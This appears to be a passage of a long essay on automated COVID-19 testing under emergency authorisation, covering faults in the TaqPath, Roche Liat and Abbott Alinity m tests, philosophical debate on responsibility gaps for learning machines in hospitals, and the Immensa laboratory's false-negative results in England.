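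By the end of 2021, the FDA had received more than 18,000 reports of problems with COVID-19 tests, according to HSToday. The reports cover tests of every kind, and many users who got a wrong result would never have known, so the total can't be used to calculate an error rate.

Under an emergency use authorization, each laboratory still decided whether a scientist would read a machine's results, so the authorization did not itself give the machine more authority. But laboratories had to make that decision with less evidence than usual about how the machine performed.

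### Three automated tests that gave false results

Thermo Fisher's TaqPath kit had a fault in its software. The kit adds a harmless virus, MS2, to each sample as a control. If the instrument detects MS2 but no coronavirus, the software calls the sample negative. If it detects neither, the preparation has failed and the result is invalid. The developers had assumed that a failed preparation would push the Ct for MS2 above 37. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2020) explained that customers' data showed poorly prepared samples could have a lower Ct. The software could therefore accept a bad sample and report a weak infection as negative.

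The same notice warned of a user error. If staff did not mix the plates thoroughly, the background signal could drift downwards and produce a false Ct, and so a false positive. Thermo Fisher told customers to stop using three versions of the software, install a new one with a different cut-off, and complete training that ended in an exam. The FDA issued its own warning on 17 August 2020, twelve days after the company's. It advised laboratories to check whether any positive samples needed retesting, MedTech Dive reports.

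Thermo Fisher's notice consists of two letters. One presents the new cut-off as a way to reduce invalid results and retests, and only the other mentions false negatives. A laboratory manager who read only the first letter would not have learned that the old software could miss infections.

Roche's cobas Liat is a small instrument that both laboratories and doctors' offices can use. A user scans two barcodes and adds the sample, and the machine does the rest. In March 2021, the FDA warned that the instrument's combined COVID-19 and influenza test could give false positives. FDA Law Blog's *Potential False Results with Roche Molecular Systems’ SARS-CoV-2 Assay* (2021) describes the two causes Roche found. Tubes sometimes leaked and blocked the light path, which mostly produced false results for influenza B and could affect later runs. Irregular heating and cooling cycles could also make a sample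 look positive for two or three viruses at once.

The FDA told users to repeat any test that was positive for more than one virus, to watch for clusters of influenza B, and to stop using the machine if they suspected either fault. Roche promised new software that would detect abnormal curves. In its notice to customers, *cobas® SARS-CoV-2 & Influenza A/B* (2021), Roche also told them to stop testing if their influenza B results rose out of line with local infection rates. A large hospital can make that comparison, but a doctor's office that runs a few tests a day would struggle to. The FDA's recall record lists the cause as unknown or undetermined by the firm, so Roche's explanation may have been incomplete.

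In the third case, a software fault made Abbott's Alinity m mix samples in a way that could cause liquid to overflow into neighbouring wells, so an uninfected person's sample could test positive because it sat beside an infected person's. The FDA's *Potential for False Positive Results with Abbott Molecular Inc. Alinity m SARS-CoV-2* (2021) told laboratories to treat every positive as provisional until Abbott had corrected the software. It also told them to consider retesting positive samples from the previous two weeks and telling patients who had tested positive since June that the result might be wrong. The FDA gave the recall its most serious classification. It issued the warning in September, so laboratories may have reported false results for about three months.

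A scientist who approved each Alinity result would probably not have caught this error, because the well contained the virus's genetic material and the curve would have looked normal. Someone who looked at the whole tray might have noticed that positives tended to be next to each other. The Roche fault was also easiest to see as a pattern across many tests. An emergency plan that kept human approval of single results but dropped monitoring for patterns across tests would have missed both faults.

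### How much of this was due to haste

These cases do not prove that emergency authorisation caused the faults, because tests that have passed ordinary review also fail and nobody has compared the two groups. The TaqPath fault is the best evidence for a link. The kit's cut-off was based on an assumption, and customers' samples showed it was wrong within five months of authorisation. A longer trial with more samples might have revealed the error before the kit went on sale.

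The kit also kept changing. FDA's *Revocation of EUA200010* (2025), the letter that ended the kit's authorisation, lists eight amendments and three reissues. Four of the amendments came before the August 2020 notice. Such changes can correct mistakes, but a laboratory that checked the kit in March may have been using a somewhat different version by July. Haste also affected purchasing, as with the emergency contracts for the Immensa laboratory in England.

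However, customers reported faults, companies investigated, and in all three cases the test stayed in use with a correction. FDA Law Blog argues that this is better than withdrawing a test that works, since losing testing capacity helps nobody. That seems right for these faults. It also means that the case for trusting a new machine early depends on people who keep looking for its errors, and such people are scarce in a pandemic.

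### Ethics with urgency

*Artificial intelligence in a crisis needs ethics with urgency*, by Tzachor, Whittlestone and colleagues (June 2020), proposes a way to use AI quickly without giving up ethical checks. According to a summary by their institute at Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (*AI in a crisis needs ethics with urgency*, 2020), the need for speed does not excuse anyone from oversight and risk assessment, so people must learn to do these as fast as they deploy the technology. Heaven (2020), in *If AI is going to help us in a crisis*, reports that for Jess Whittlestone this means anticipating problems, building safer and more reliable systems, and involving technical experts at every stage.

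Much of this has to happen before the emergency. A laboratory can write and test its rules for automatic release beforehand, then set only the cut-offs once it knows the virus. The proposal is less helpful to an unprepared laboratory director with 20,000 samples waiting, because it gives no standard for how much evidence is enough when delay also does harm.

Crisis standards of care give hospitals an older model. In 2009 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, described these as a substantial change in the care a hospital can deliver, made necessary by a disaster and formally declared by a state government. Hospitals are meant to stretch their staff and supplies first, and lower the standard of care only when that fails. By the same logic, a hospital should try borrowed staff and remote control before it lets a machine decide alone. The formal declaration matters for accountability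 because it records who lowered the standard and when.

The FDA's 2025 guidance is the most detailed of these models, although it concerns unreviewed tests, not robots. Before tolerating such tests, the agency intends to weigh the public need, the benefits and risks, the available alternatives, and any safeguards against false results. These include an experienced manufacturer, independent evaluation, a second test to confirm results, and telling the public that the test is unreviewed. The FDA also intends to state the scope and duration of each policy of tolerating them, reconsider it periodically, and end it once authorised tests can meet the need. The guidance is not binding and contains no numerical thresholds.

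A laboratory could apply similar conditions to its software. It might allow automatic release only for clear negatives from people outside hospital, and only while the wait for review exceeds 24 hours. The permission would lapse after 30 days unless the director renewed it in writing. Staff would retest a random sample of the released negatives every day. The laboratory would also have to keep enough trained scientists to resume human review when the permission ended.

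### What the public accepted

The largest of the surveys on pandemic robots comes from China. Jiang and Cheng (2021), in *Public Perception and Reception of Robotic Applications in Public Health Emergencies*, analysed 1,667 online responses from November 2020. People rated how important they found each use of robots, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Use | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Disinfection | 4.52 |
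| Measuring temperature | 4.27 |
| Delivering meals and medicine | 4.23 |
| Help with remote diagnosis | 3.70 |
| Throat swabs | 3.66 |
| Chatting and entertainment | 3.14 |

Support was highest for simple jobs with little physical contact. Respondents disagreed more about throat swabs than about disinfection. On average, they rated the importance of safety at 4.55 and privacy at 4.35, although the researchers had expected them to care little about privacy. About 71% rejected the statement that they would rather be unattended than have a robot around. Medical workers were the most positive occupational group, perhaps because robots had spared them dangerous work.

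The sample does not represent China. Respondents passed the questionnaire on to people they knew, and 93.6% of respondents had a university degree or were studying for one. The outbreak in China was also largely under control by the time of the survey. More importantly, nobody asked respondents how much a robot should be allowed to decide. Someone who welcomes a robot that swabs throats may still want a doctor to choose who gets swabbed.

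A much smaller survey cited by Jiang and Cheng, of 41 medical workers in Colombia, came closer to addressing that question. The workers found robots useful in the pandemic but agreed that robots should do only repetitive, noncritical tasks. Only 12 of the 41 (29.3%) were clearly unworried about being replaced, so concern for their jobs may have influenced their answers. Neither survey provides much support for letting robots make medical decisions, even in an emergency.

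### How long emergency permissions lasted

Researchers at the University of Cambridge warned during the pandemic that relaxing ethical requirements could do harm well after it ended. In the United States, emergency permissions outlasted the emergency. The FDA began phasing out unreviewed tests in November 2021, but authorised ones stayed in use. The public health emergency ended on 11 May 2023, but emergency use authorisations continued because they rest on separate declarations, according to FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19*. The Secretary of Health and Human Services did not determine until June 2026 that the circumstances no longer justified them. The declarations for devices will end on 26 December 2026, almost seven years after the first was made.

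Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that ending the emergency declarations would reinforce confidence that emergency powers are "temporary and targeted", Respiratory Therapy reports. The history of such powers suggests that they are temporary only if somebody acts to end them. The FDA revoked the TaqPath authorisation in December 2025 at the manufacturer's request, when no usable kits remained in distribution. An earlier declaration, covering tests for the respiratory virus enterovirus D68, lasted from February 2015 to February 2023, according to an FDA notice (2023).

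A long-lasting permission can still be a good one. Some emergency products turn out to work well, and the FDA later put the Roche test through its ordinary review. Manufacturers whose ordinary applications are pending when the declarations end may generally keep selling their devices. But these dates apply only to products, so a laboratory that let software release negative results during a surge has no federal deadline for ending that arrangement and has to end it itself.

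The newest American plans barely address that choice. The FDA's 2025 guidance treats a test's complexity as a risk and its capacity as a benefit, but none of its four main factors concerns who reads the results. In November 2026, the agency completed its advice on validating emergency tests, which now asks for fewer analytical tests, according to the headline of RAPS's *FDA slashes number of analytical tests for IVDs*. This should bring tests to patients sooner, but it may also leave laboratories to discover more of the faults themselves.

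Automated tests are already in use under new emergency permissions. LabMedica's *WHO Emergency Listing Supports Rapid Molecular Testing for Ebola Outbreak Response* (2026) reported in September that the World Health Organization had listed a Cepheid test for use in an Ebola outbreak. In November, Newsroom America reported a US emergency use authorization for a test on Roche's Liat that detects syphilis, herpes and mpox in about 15 minutes. A government programme had independently evaluated that test, one of the safeguards the FDA now recommends.

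## Who is responsible when a robot's choice causes harm

Emergency permissions determine which machines a hospital may use, but not who is responsible when one harms a patient. That question is difficult partly because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart listed four in 1968, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) revise his list for artificial intelligence in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. For a hospital robot, the meanings that matter most are causing harm, being to blame for it, having to answer for it and having to pay for it.

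### One nosebleed, four kinds of responsibility

Suppose a swab robot pushes a swab too deep, and the patient bleeds badly enough to spend a night in hospital. A force sensor in the robot's arm had drifted since its last service. A technician had a foot on the stop pedal but could not see inside the patient's nose.

- Causing harm: the robot's arm caused the bleeding. The technician who started it, the engineers who chose the sensor and the hospital that bought the robot also helped to cause it, whether or not any of them did anything wrong.
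- Being to blame: someone is to blame only if they did wrong and have no good excuse. A manager who skipped a service to save money would be to blame. If the hospital serviced the robot on schedule and nobody could have known about the drift, perhaps no one is.
- Having to answer: the patient can fairly ask what happened and why the hospital used a robot at all. The hospital owes them an explanation even if it did nothing wrong, and the maker probably does too.
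- Having to pay: the law may make the hospital, the maker or an insurer compensate the patient, in some cases without proof of fault.

Skipped maintenance on a robot changes who is to blame for the harm, but the hospital has to answer for it either way. People who don't separate these meanings of "responsible" easily talk past each other. One says somebody must be responsible, meaning somebody must pay, and another replies that nobody is, meaning nobody is to blame.

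### The argument that nobody is to blame

The philosophical debate began with Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be blamed for it. Matthias argues that an ordinary machine's operating manual transfers control from the maker to the user by specifying what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

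Machines that learn upset this arrangement. The programmer of a conventional program writes every line and can find and correct a mistake. A neural network instead adjusts many numerical weights to fit examples, and its developers can find out what it has learned only by testing it. Some systems also keep learning by trial and error while in use. They have to make mistakes to improve, and earlier test results may no longer apply because the system has changed.

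Matthias gives the example of a program that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images. Its developers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. A healthy person wrongly diagnosed with cancer may suffer badly, but Matthias thinks the programmer is not to blame for choosing the less dangerous error. He also rejects the remedy of having a pathologist check each result, because the program is meant for places without one. A laboratory that runs out of reviewers during a surge is in a similar position.

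Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and looks for someone to blame:

- The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. If it makes its own choices, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- The commanding officer would be responsible for a stray artillery shell, but has no such control over a weapon that really chooses its own targets.
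- The machine cannot be punished, because punishment requires suffering that people would take seriously.

Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to blame.

The two papers support an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are to blame for harm only if they had control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
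2. Nobody controls or foresees the particular act of a learning machine.
3. The machine itself cannot be to blame.
4. Therefore, when such an act causes harm, nobody is to blame.

Matthias thought giving up learning machines was unrealistic, so he called for changes in moral practice and the law. Sparrow went further and concluded that armies should not use autonomous weapons. He argued that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because that is the least an army owes the people it kills.

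Sparrow wrote only about weapons, and his conclusion does not transfer easily to hospitals. Patients have usually agreed to a test, and the machine is there to help them. Medicine also accepts that nobody is to blame for some harms, such as an unpredictable allergic reaction. But Sparrow adds that grieving relatives are entitled to know why someone died and who was responsible, and a patient's relatives have at least as strong a claim.

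### Somebody chose to use the machine

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that even if nobody controls what a learning machine does in a particular case, somebody decided to use it. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) illustrates this objection with a hospital's management team that lets a machine divide money among treatments. The managers would have been responsible for a bad result if they had divided the money themselves, and Di Nucci sees no reason why they should escape responsibility by choosing a machine to do it.

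Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even if the outcome is bad. People who take a dispute to an arbitrator may be making the best available choice, but the arbitrator makes the ruling. A weakness of this comparison is that a machine, unlike an arbitrator, cannot explain its decision or answer for it.

Responsibility depends largely on what people have to foresee. Matthias accepts that a maker can predict a machine's average performance, but he doesn't think this helps assign responsibility, because the machine can still make errors. That seems too strict. A laboratory that knows its software misses one infection in a thousand can foresee that it will miss some, though not whose. Surgeons may likewise know how many patients die from an operation but not which ones will. People judge surgeons by whether the risk was reasonable, whether the patient knew about it and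 whether the surgeon watched for trouble, and they can judge a laboratory in the same way.

The objection therefore closes a large part of the gap. If a hospital takes an unreasonable risk, hides it or stops looking for errors, someone is to blame for that. The gap remains only in cases where everyone took reasonable care and a patient still came to harm.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that robots may sometimes cause harm for which no one is to blame. Society tolerates the same when a bridge or building collapses despite all reasonable precautions. For robots, Simpson and Müller would require a failure rate as low as is technically feasible and as little risk as possible for each person affected.

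Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has yet settled what precautions are reasonable for a machine that can behave unexpectedly, and that engineers should not decide this alone. They point to medical negligence, where courts have become less willing to let doctors define acceptable care because professional opinion can favour the profession. A laboratory and its software supplier likewise have an interest in how many missed infections count as acceptable, so patients and public health agencies should help set that number.

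### Blaming the institution

The argument for a responsibility gap is also mainly about blaming individuals, but people blame hospitals and companies too. It was hard to blame any one person for the failure of the Mayo Clinic's filter for burst blood cells, but it is fair to blame the laboratory as a whole for not testing its software enough.

When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to tell who is to blame. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, bureaucracies and companies could produce such gaps in blame without machines that learn, and artificial intelligence adds new versions of the problem. Their example is an automated car whose behaviour depends on its driver, its maker, two software companies, data from other drivers and several public agencies.

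There is good reason to treat a company differently from a robot when assigning blame, even though neither has feelings. A company can lose money, admit a mistake through its directors and change how it works, while a swab robot can do none of these by itself. This difference remains even if punishment requires the ability to suffer, as Sparrow holds, which would mean that nobody can punish either one.

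Blaming only the institution can protect the manager who cut the testing budget. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can regularly avoid blame have less incentive to prevent harm. An inquiry should therefore look for individual fault even if it expects to find mostly institutional failure.

### Answering without being at fault

Even when nobody was careless, someone may still have to answer for the harm. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, uses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. People would think badly of a driver who shrugged this off as bad luck. Kiener concludes that the driver owes the family an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and could not have prevented the accident.

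He calls this duty "strict moral answerability". It applies to anyone who meets two conditions:

- They caused the harm or contributed to it.
- They had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

When a self-driving vehicle kills someone, the engineers, testers, regulators, interface designers and users may all meet both conditions. A small contribution is enough, and sharing the duty to answer for the death does not remove it. An engineer whose backup system was never used did not contribute to the death and does not have to answer for it, even if that system would also have failed.

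Kiener therefore thinks that artificial intelligence produces too many responsible people, not too few. This is a practical problem because a victim cannot question all of them, and choosing only a few would be arbitrary.

One solution is for somebody to volunteer to take responsibility. Kiener argues that people in a suitable position can do this by declaring it, and that others can then fairly hold them to it. He developed the account further in a book (Kiener, 2025). Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, made a similar proposal for military robots, in which a person of high enough standing would sign a "blank check" accepting responsibility for whatever the machines do.

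A laboratory director who signs the rules for automatic release does something close to this. If the director has no power to inspect the software, demand more testing or switch it off, the signature is worth little, because the laboratory has only chosen in advance who will take the blame.

Defenders of the gap can reply that having to answer for harm is different from being to blame for it, so the gap in blame remains. Kiener asks them why anyone would still need blame once people reliably answer for harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that blame motivates people to take care and expresses a society's commitment to its rules. These are good reasons to blame careless people, but much weaker reasons to want a culprit when everyone was careful. In those cases, an honest explanation is probably the most a patient can fairly ask of any individual.

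### No gap, or several

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates any gap in responsibility. Danaher summarizes the argument as two cases. If people can trace a machine's act to a human being, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If they can't, nobody is a suitable target for blame and the demand for one is mistaken, so there is still no gap.

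The second half of this argument is less convincing. Nobody looks for a culprit when a planet moves, as Kiener remarks, but people design, sell and switch on robots. A patient can reasonably expect someone to take responsibility for a hospital machine. Tigard's argument works best against the assumption that someone must be to blame for every injury.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take nearly the opposite view and find four gaps. The first is the gap in blame that Matthias described. The others are:

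- A gap in moral accountability, when people cannot explain their own decisions to each other. For example, a doctor may pass on a diagnosis from software without being able to give the reasons for it.
- A gap in public accountability, when a public body cannot explain its decisions to citizens, perhaps because it relies on a private supplier that keeps its system secret.
- A gap in active responsibility, when the people who design or use a machine do not see preventing harm as their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it.

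Each gap needs its own remedy. Software that shows how it reached a decision may help the doctor, but it won't make a secretive supplier disclose its files. A compensation fund can pay a patient without anyone finding out what went wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose addressing all four gaps by designing for meaningful human control.

In a pandemic, the gap in active responsibility is probably the most important of the four, because a laboratory can close it before anyone gets hurt. For instance, it can give one named person the job of checking whether its test might miss new variants of the virus.

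### When a gap might be welcome

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are good when people face tragic choices, in which they have to sacrifice one moral obligation to meet another. Doctors faced such choices early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they had too few ventilators. They could pretend that the choice was not tragic, pass it to somebody else, or make it themselves and live with the guilt.

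Danaher argues that passing a choice to another person only moves the distress to them, whereas a machine feels none. If software allocated ventilators, no doctor would have to bear that burden, as long as people did not insist on tracing the decision back to a doctor. He limits this argument to tragic choices and reliable machines, and he wants open discussion before anyone delegates such a choice.

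Critics worry about "agency laundering", in which people use a machine to hide their own part in a decision. Danaher answers that nobody ought to carry the blame for a truly tragic choice, so leaving one to a machine doesn't hide any blame that a person should bear. He concedes that some people will call a choice tragic just to escape responsibility. For unexpected harm, he suggests insurance funds that pay victims without making any individual liable.

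Few robots used in the COVID-19 pandemic made tragic choices. A patient either has the virus or doesn't, so a missed infection is an error. Choosing a Ct cut-off comes closer to a tragic choice because reducing missed infections usually increases false alarms, but a committee can decide on the cut-off calmly in advance. Even if software allocated ventilators, a hospital could spare its doctors the blame and still explain to a family which rule the software followed.

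### Blaming the nearest person

People can also make the opposite error and blame somebody who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish examines the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a key tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

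Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse. But designers had given them a poor control room, managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters, and regulators had neglected valve maintenance. Blaming only the operators left out most of the people who could have prevented the accident.

Her more recent example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The company employed a safety driver to watch the car's systems and take over in an emergency, and that driver faced possible criminal charges.

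A technician beside a swab robot could easily end up in the same position. After the imagined nosebleed, an inquiry might note that the technician did not press the stop pedal in time. It should also ask whether they could see the force on the swab, how many robots they were watching and whether anyone had told them that the sensor could drift. The same goes for a laboratory scientist whose name is on a batch of results but who had less than a second to read each one.

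Fear of a responsibility gap can lead to this kind of scapegoating. If an institution believes every injury needs a culprit, the nurse or technician in the room is the easiest person to name. Sparrow saw the same danger for the commanding officer, who might be punished for a machine's choice. A hospital can reduce the risk by writing down, before it uses a robot, what each person can control and is therefore responsible for.

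### Making the robot a legal person

In 2017, the European Parliament adopted a resolution asking the European Commission to consider a new legal status for the most sophisticated robots. As "electronic persons", these robots would themselves be responsible for repairing the damage they cause.

Treating a robot as a legal person has a precedent in companies, which are legal persons although they have no body or mind of their own. A company can own money, take out insurance and appear in court. If a swab robot had the same status and its own fund, an injured patient could claim from the fund without working out whether the maker, the hospital or the software supplier made the mistake. Danaher mentions a related proposal by the philosopher Christian List, who argues that it may be plausible to treat some artificial intelligence systems like organised groups and give them a form of moral and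 legal responsibility.

If a robot were made a legal person and had to compensate patients, the money would have to come from the maker or the hospital, because a robot earns nothing unless somebody pays it. Ordinary insurance could compensate patients without creating a new legal person. If the robot's fund were too small, the patient might also lose the chance to claim the rest from the company that built it. Danaher reports a wider concern that people will use autonomous machines to escape their duty to repair harm.

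Electronic personhood would also do little for the other kinds of responsibility. A company has directors who can explain what it did, but a swab robot can't tell a patient why the hospital skipped a maintenance check. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that such schemes distract from blame and preventing harm. A rich company may treat compensation as a cost of business, and no one would have to pay for risky conduct that has not yet hurt anyone.

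Sparrow's account of punishment suggests that a machine could deserve blame only if it could suffer, and that people would then owe it the same moral concern as a human being. Hospitals use robots in infectious wards partly because nobody has to worry about what happens to them, but that reason would not apply to a robot that could deserve blame.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the makers and users of AI systems rather than on the systems themselves. This is the better approach because makers and users can change what a machine does next time.

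### Two machines that miss the same variant

Two hypothetical machines show where these positions differ. Both read PCR results for two of the virus's genes in a hospital laboratory and release negative results without human review.

The first machine follows a fixed table. It calls a sample positive if both genes have a Ct of 35 or less, and negative otherwise. The second is a neural network trained on 100,000 curves that experts had read. Its supplier stopped the training before selling it, and the laboratory validated it on 2,000 stored samples, on which it made only two errors.

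Then a new variant appears with a mutation that makes one of the two genes hard to detect, so that gene's curve rises late and has an unusual shape. Both machines report infected people as negative. A nurse with a false negative goes back to work on a cancer ward and infects a patient, who dies.

The main positions assign responsibility as follows:

- Matthias would hold the programmer of the fixed table responsible, or the laboratory if it set the table itself. For the network's error, he would probably find nobody to blame.
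- Sparrow would probably hold the laboratory responsible in both cases. His argument concerns machines with something like aims of their own, and neither program has any.
- Di Nucci would hold the managers who chose the machine responsible in both cases.
- Simpson and Müller would blame whoever wrote a careless table. They would accept that nobody is to blame for the network if its risk was as low as was feasible.
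- Kiener would expect the developers, the laboratory and probably the regulator to answer to the family in both cases, and would blame only those who turned out to be at fault.
- Tigard would look for a person to whom the error can fairly be traced. If there was none, he would deny that anything was missing.
- Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would ask separately who is to blame, who can explain the result and who had the job of watching for variants.
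- Danaher would have no special reason to welcome a gap in either case, because reading a test is not a tragic choice.
- Supporters of electronic personhood might let the network's own fund pay, though neither program is the kind of sophisticated robot that the Parliament had in mind.

The fixed table is the easier case. Anyone who read it could have seen that the machine would miss every infection in which one gene became hard to detect. Viruses mutate, so this problem was foreseeable, and whoever approved the table without considering it is at least partly to blame. The mistake resembles the one at the Immensa laboratory, where the thresholds were set wrongly.

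Nobody could have found the network's error by reading its weights, and the validation samples could not include a variant that did not yet exist. But the network had stopped learning, so its behaviour did not change after the laboratory tested it. The laboratory also knew that a new variant might appear, though it could not know how the network would respond to one.

Blame for the network's error therefore depends on timing. Suppose the laboratory tracks its share of positive results and sees it fall while more people arrive at the hospital with COVID-19. There may be nobody to blame for the patients the network misjudged before then. If the laboratory keeps releasing negative results after that, its managers are to blame for each further error they could have prevented. A laboratory that chose not to track the share has a weaker excuse even for the early errors.

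The gap can arise even when the software does not learn. Suppose the fixed table were changed to count a sample as positive if the test detected either gene, and the test missed both in a very unusual variant. The table would have been reasonable and the error hard to foresee, so there might be nobody to blame for the first missed infections. Learned software makes such cases more likely because people can find fewer of its errors by inspection.

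In every version, the laboratory owes the dead patient's family an explanation. It can show them which line failed if the program used the fixed table. With the network, it may never be able to explain exactly why the program misread the curve, but it can still tell them how it tested the program, what warnings it looked for and when it stopped releasing results.

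## The false negative results at the Immensa laboratory

The closest real case to the fixed table happened in 2021 at a private laboratory in Wolverhampton, England. Staff of Immensa Health Clinic, the British subsidiary of Dante Labs, set the wrong threshold between positive and negative PCR results, and the equipment applied it to sample after sample. Between 2 September and 12 October, the laboratory ran about 417,000 tests for NHS Test and Trace, the government's testing service.

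The fullest account is the *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation*, published by the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) in November 2022. UKHSA had absorbed Test and Trace on 1 October 2021, while the errors were continuing.

### How many results were wrong

The number of false negatives is known only from estimates. UKHSA estimated that the laboratory should have found 52,000 positives, given how many samples came from care homes, workplaces and test centres for people with symptoms, but it had reported 9,000. The difference is the 43,000 false negatives in the UK government's announcement of 15 October 2021, *Testing at private lab suspended following NHS Test and Trace investigation*. UKHSA later lowered the estimate to about 39,000. On either figure, the laboratory missed about four in five infections.

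Hounsome, Herr and colleagues later published the agency's own analysis of the consequences in a journal, as *Epidemiological impact of a large number of false negative SARS-CoV-2 test results* (2024). They compared the worst-hit parts of South West England with similar areas elsewhere, and estimate that the errors led to about 24,000 extra reportable cases there, with a range of 6,000 to 34,000. Using their model, they convert the central figure to about 55,000 extra infections, or roughly 1.5 for each false negative. If the same conversion holds at both ends of the range, the number of extra infections could be between about 14,000 and 78,000.

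BBC News' *Immensa lab errors may have led to 23 Covid-19 deaths* reports that the agency also found a rise in hospital admissions and estimated 23 extra deaths. The estimate of deaths is less certain than the estimate of cases because it needs another step of modelling. The epidemiologist Deepti Gurdasani had given an early estimate of up to 200,000 infections and more than 1,000 deaths. The later figures deserve more weight because they rest on a comparison of recorded cases, although they cover only the worst-hit areas and come from the agency that held the contract.

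False negatives also caused harm that these figures don't include. A 71-year-old woman who lived alone told Good Law Project, a campaign group, that she missed out on support because she had no positive PCR result.

### Two contracts and no accreditation

Test and Trace signed its first contract with Immensa on 4 September 2020, under emergency rules that required no competition. According to Good Law Project's *PCR Test Scandal Finally Published* (2022), the contract was worth £119 million and Immensa was four months old. The samples first went to Dante's laboratory in Italy, and from January 2021 some went to Wolverhampton.

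Immensa received a second contract, worth £50 million, in July 2021 to provide extra capacity. Good Law Project writes that neither contract went through normal tendering, but UKHSA says the second followed a small competition among approved suppliers. Immensa entered the network through the emergency award, but the errors happened under the second contract, which officials had more time to prepare.

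Both contracts required accreditation, in which an independent body inspects a laboratory and confirms that it can run a particular test competently at a particular site. In Britain the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) does this, and accreditation is customary but not compulsory. UKAS had stopped its visits early in the pandemic and then had a backlog, so Test and Trace decided not to apply the accreditation clauses. The investigators found no written record of that decision. For the second contract, bidders had to say whether they were willing to become accredited. Test and Trace automatically rejected any that were unwilling, but it had no formal process for following up with those that said they were willing.

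Immensa applied to UKAS for accreditation, but only for its private testing, such as tests for travellers. In August 2021 it told UKAS that it no longer used its PerkinElmer test for private customers and sought accreditation for a test made by Nonacus instead. Two weeks later it began the government work with the PerkinElmer test. On 17 September UKAS assessors conditionally recommended the laboratory for accreditation on the Nonacus test, while its PerkinElmer tests were missing most infections. Even full accreditation for the private work would not have covered the PerkinElmer test.

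### Approval on paper

Test and Trace had its own substitute for accreditation, an audit form with 34 criteria. Its staff completed the form from documents the laboratory sent, without visiting the site. In December 2020 the head of the validation team allowed Wolverhampton to start on condition that the missing documents arrived the following week. The form was still incomplete when the first contract ended in March 2021.

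Staff finally approved all 34 criteria on 26 August 2021, a week before testing resumed. The form recorded that the laboratory was accredited to a standard for medical devices. According to UKAS, this accreditation gives no assurance that a laboratory can perform diagnostic tests. In a report dated the same day, Immensa stated that its PerkinElmer test had found every positive trial sample and produced no false positives. The investigators could not tell whether the threshold was already wrong and the samples were too easy to reveal it, or whether somebody set it wrongly afterwards.

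At a meeting on 31 August, the laboratory was given permission to open on condition that it supplied a full verification report within 14 days. There is no record that it did, and the validation team told the investigators it had not known about the request.

The contract also gave Immensa little reason to monitor its accuracy. Ten days before testing began, the two sides cut the performance indicators to turnaround time, capacity and the share of tests that gave no valid result, none of which shows whether a result is right. Test and Trace assigned an outside virologist to each of its large Lighthouse laboratories but not to Immensa, and the investigators heard that money was tight.

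Welsh officials had already complained in February 2021 that the laboratory was finding suspiciously many infections among care home staff without symptoms. Test and Trace asked Immensa for an explanation and pasted it into its reply to the officials. Welsh microbiologists sent a more detailed report in April, but neither side can find a reply to it. Because the complaint was about too many positives, pursuing it might not have prevented the later false negatives. But it showed that outsiders could spot a possible fault from the laboratory's share of positive results.

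### Five weeks of warnings

In September 2021, people who tested positive on a lateral flow test, a rapid test that needs no laboratory, were supposed to confirm the result by PCR. Many in the South West then received a negative PCR result. These are the main events in UKHSA's timeline:

| Date in 2021 | What people saw or the data showed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | At a Bristol school, 60 of 62 people with positive lateral flow tests had negative PCR results | The regional health team logged a local incident |
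| 11 September | Immensa's share of positives jumped from 0.8% to 6.9%, then fell back | Nobody noticed |
| 16 September | More callers to the national helpline reported conflicting results | The national incident centre asked the helpline to collect the reports |
| 22 September | A test site in Weston-super-Mare reported fewer positives since its samples started going to Immensa | The centre opened a formal incident but concentrated on lateral flow tests |
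| 23–27 September | Immensa's share of positives rose as high as 18.9%, then fell to 0.4% | Nobody noticed |
| 30 September | A review found two people with a negative result from Immensa and a later positive from another laboratory | The records show no clear action |
| 7 October | Analysts showed that the conflicts clustered in certain regions | Officials looked seriously at PCR errors for the first time |
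| 12 October | Staff found that Immensa's share of positives was exceptionally low | UKHSA suspended testing there |

If the errors were spread evenly over the 41 days, closing the laboratory on 22 September would have prevented about 19,000 of them. Acting within a day on one email from a test site would have been hard, but retesting a few dozen of Immensa's negative samples elsewhere would have been quick.

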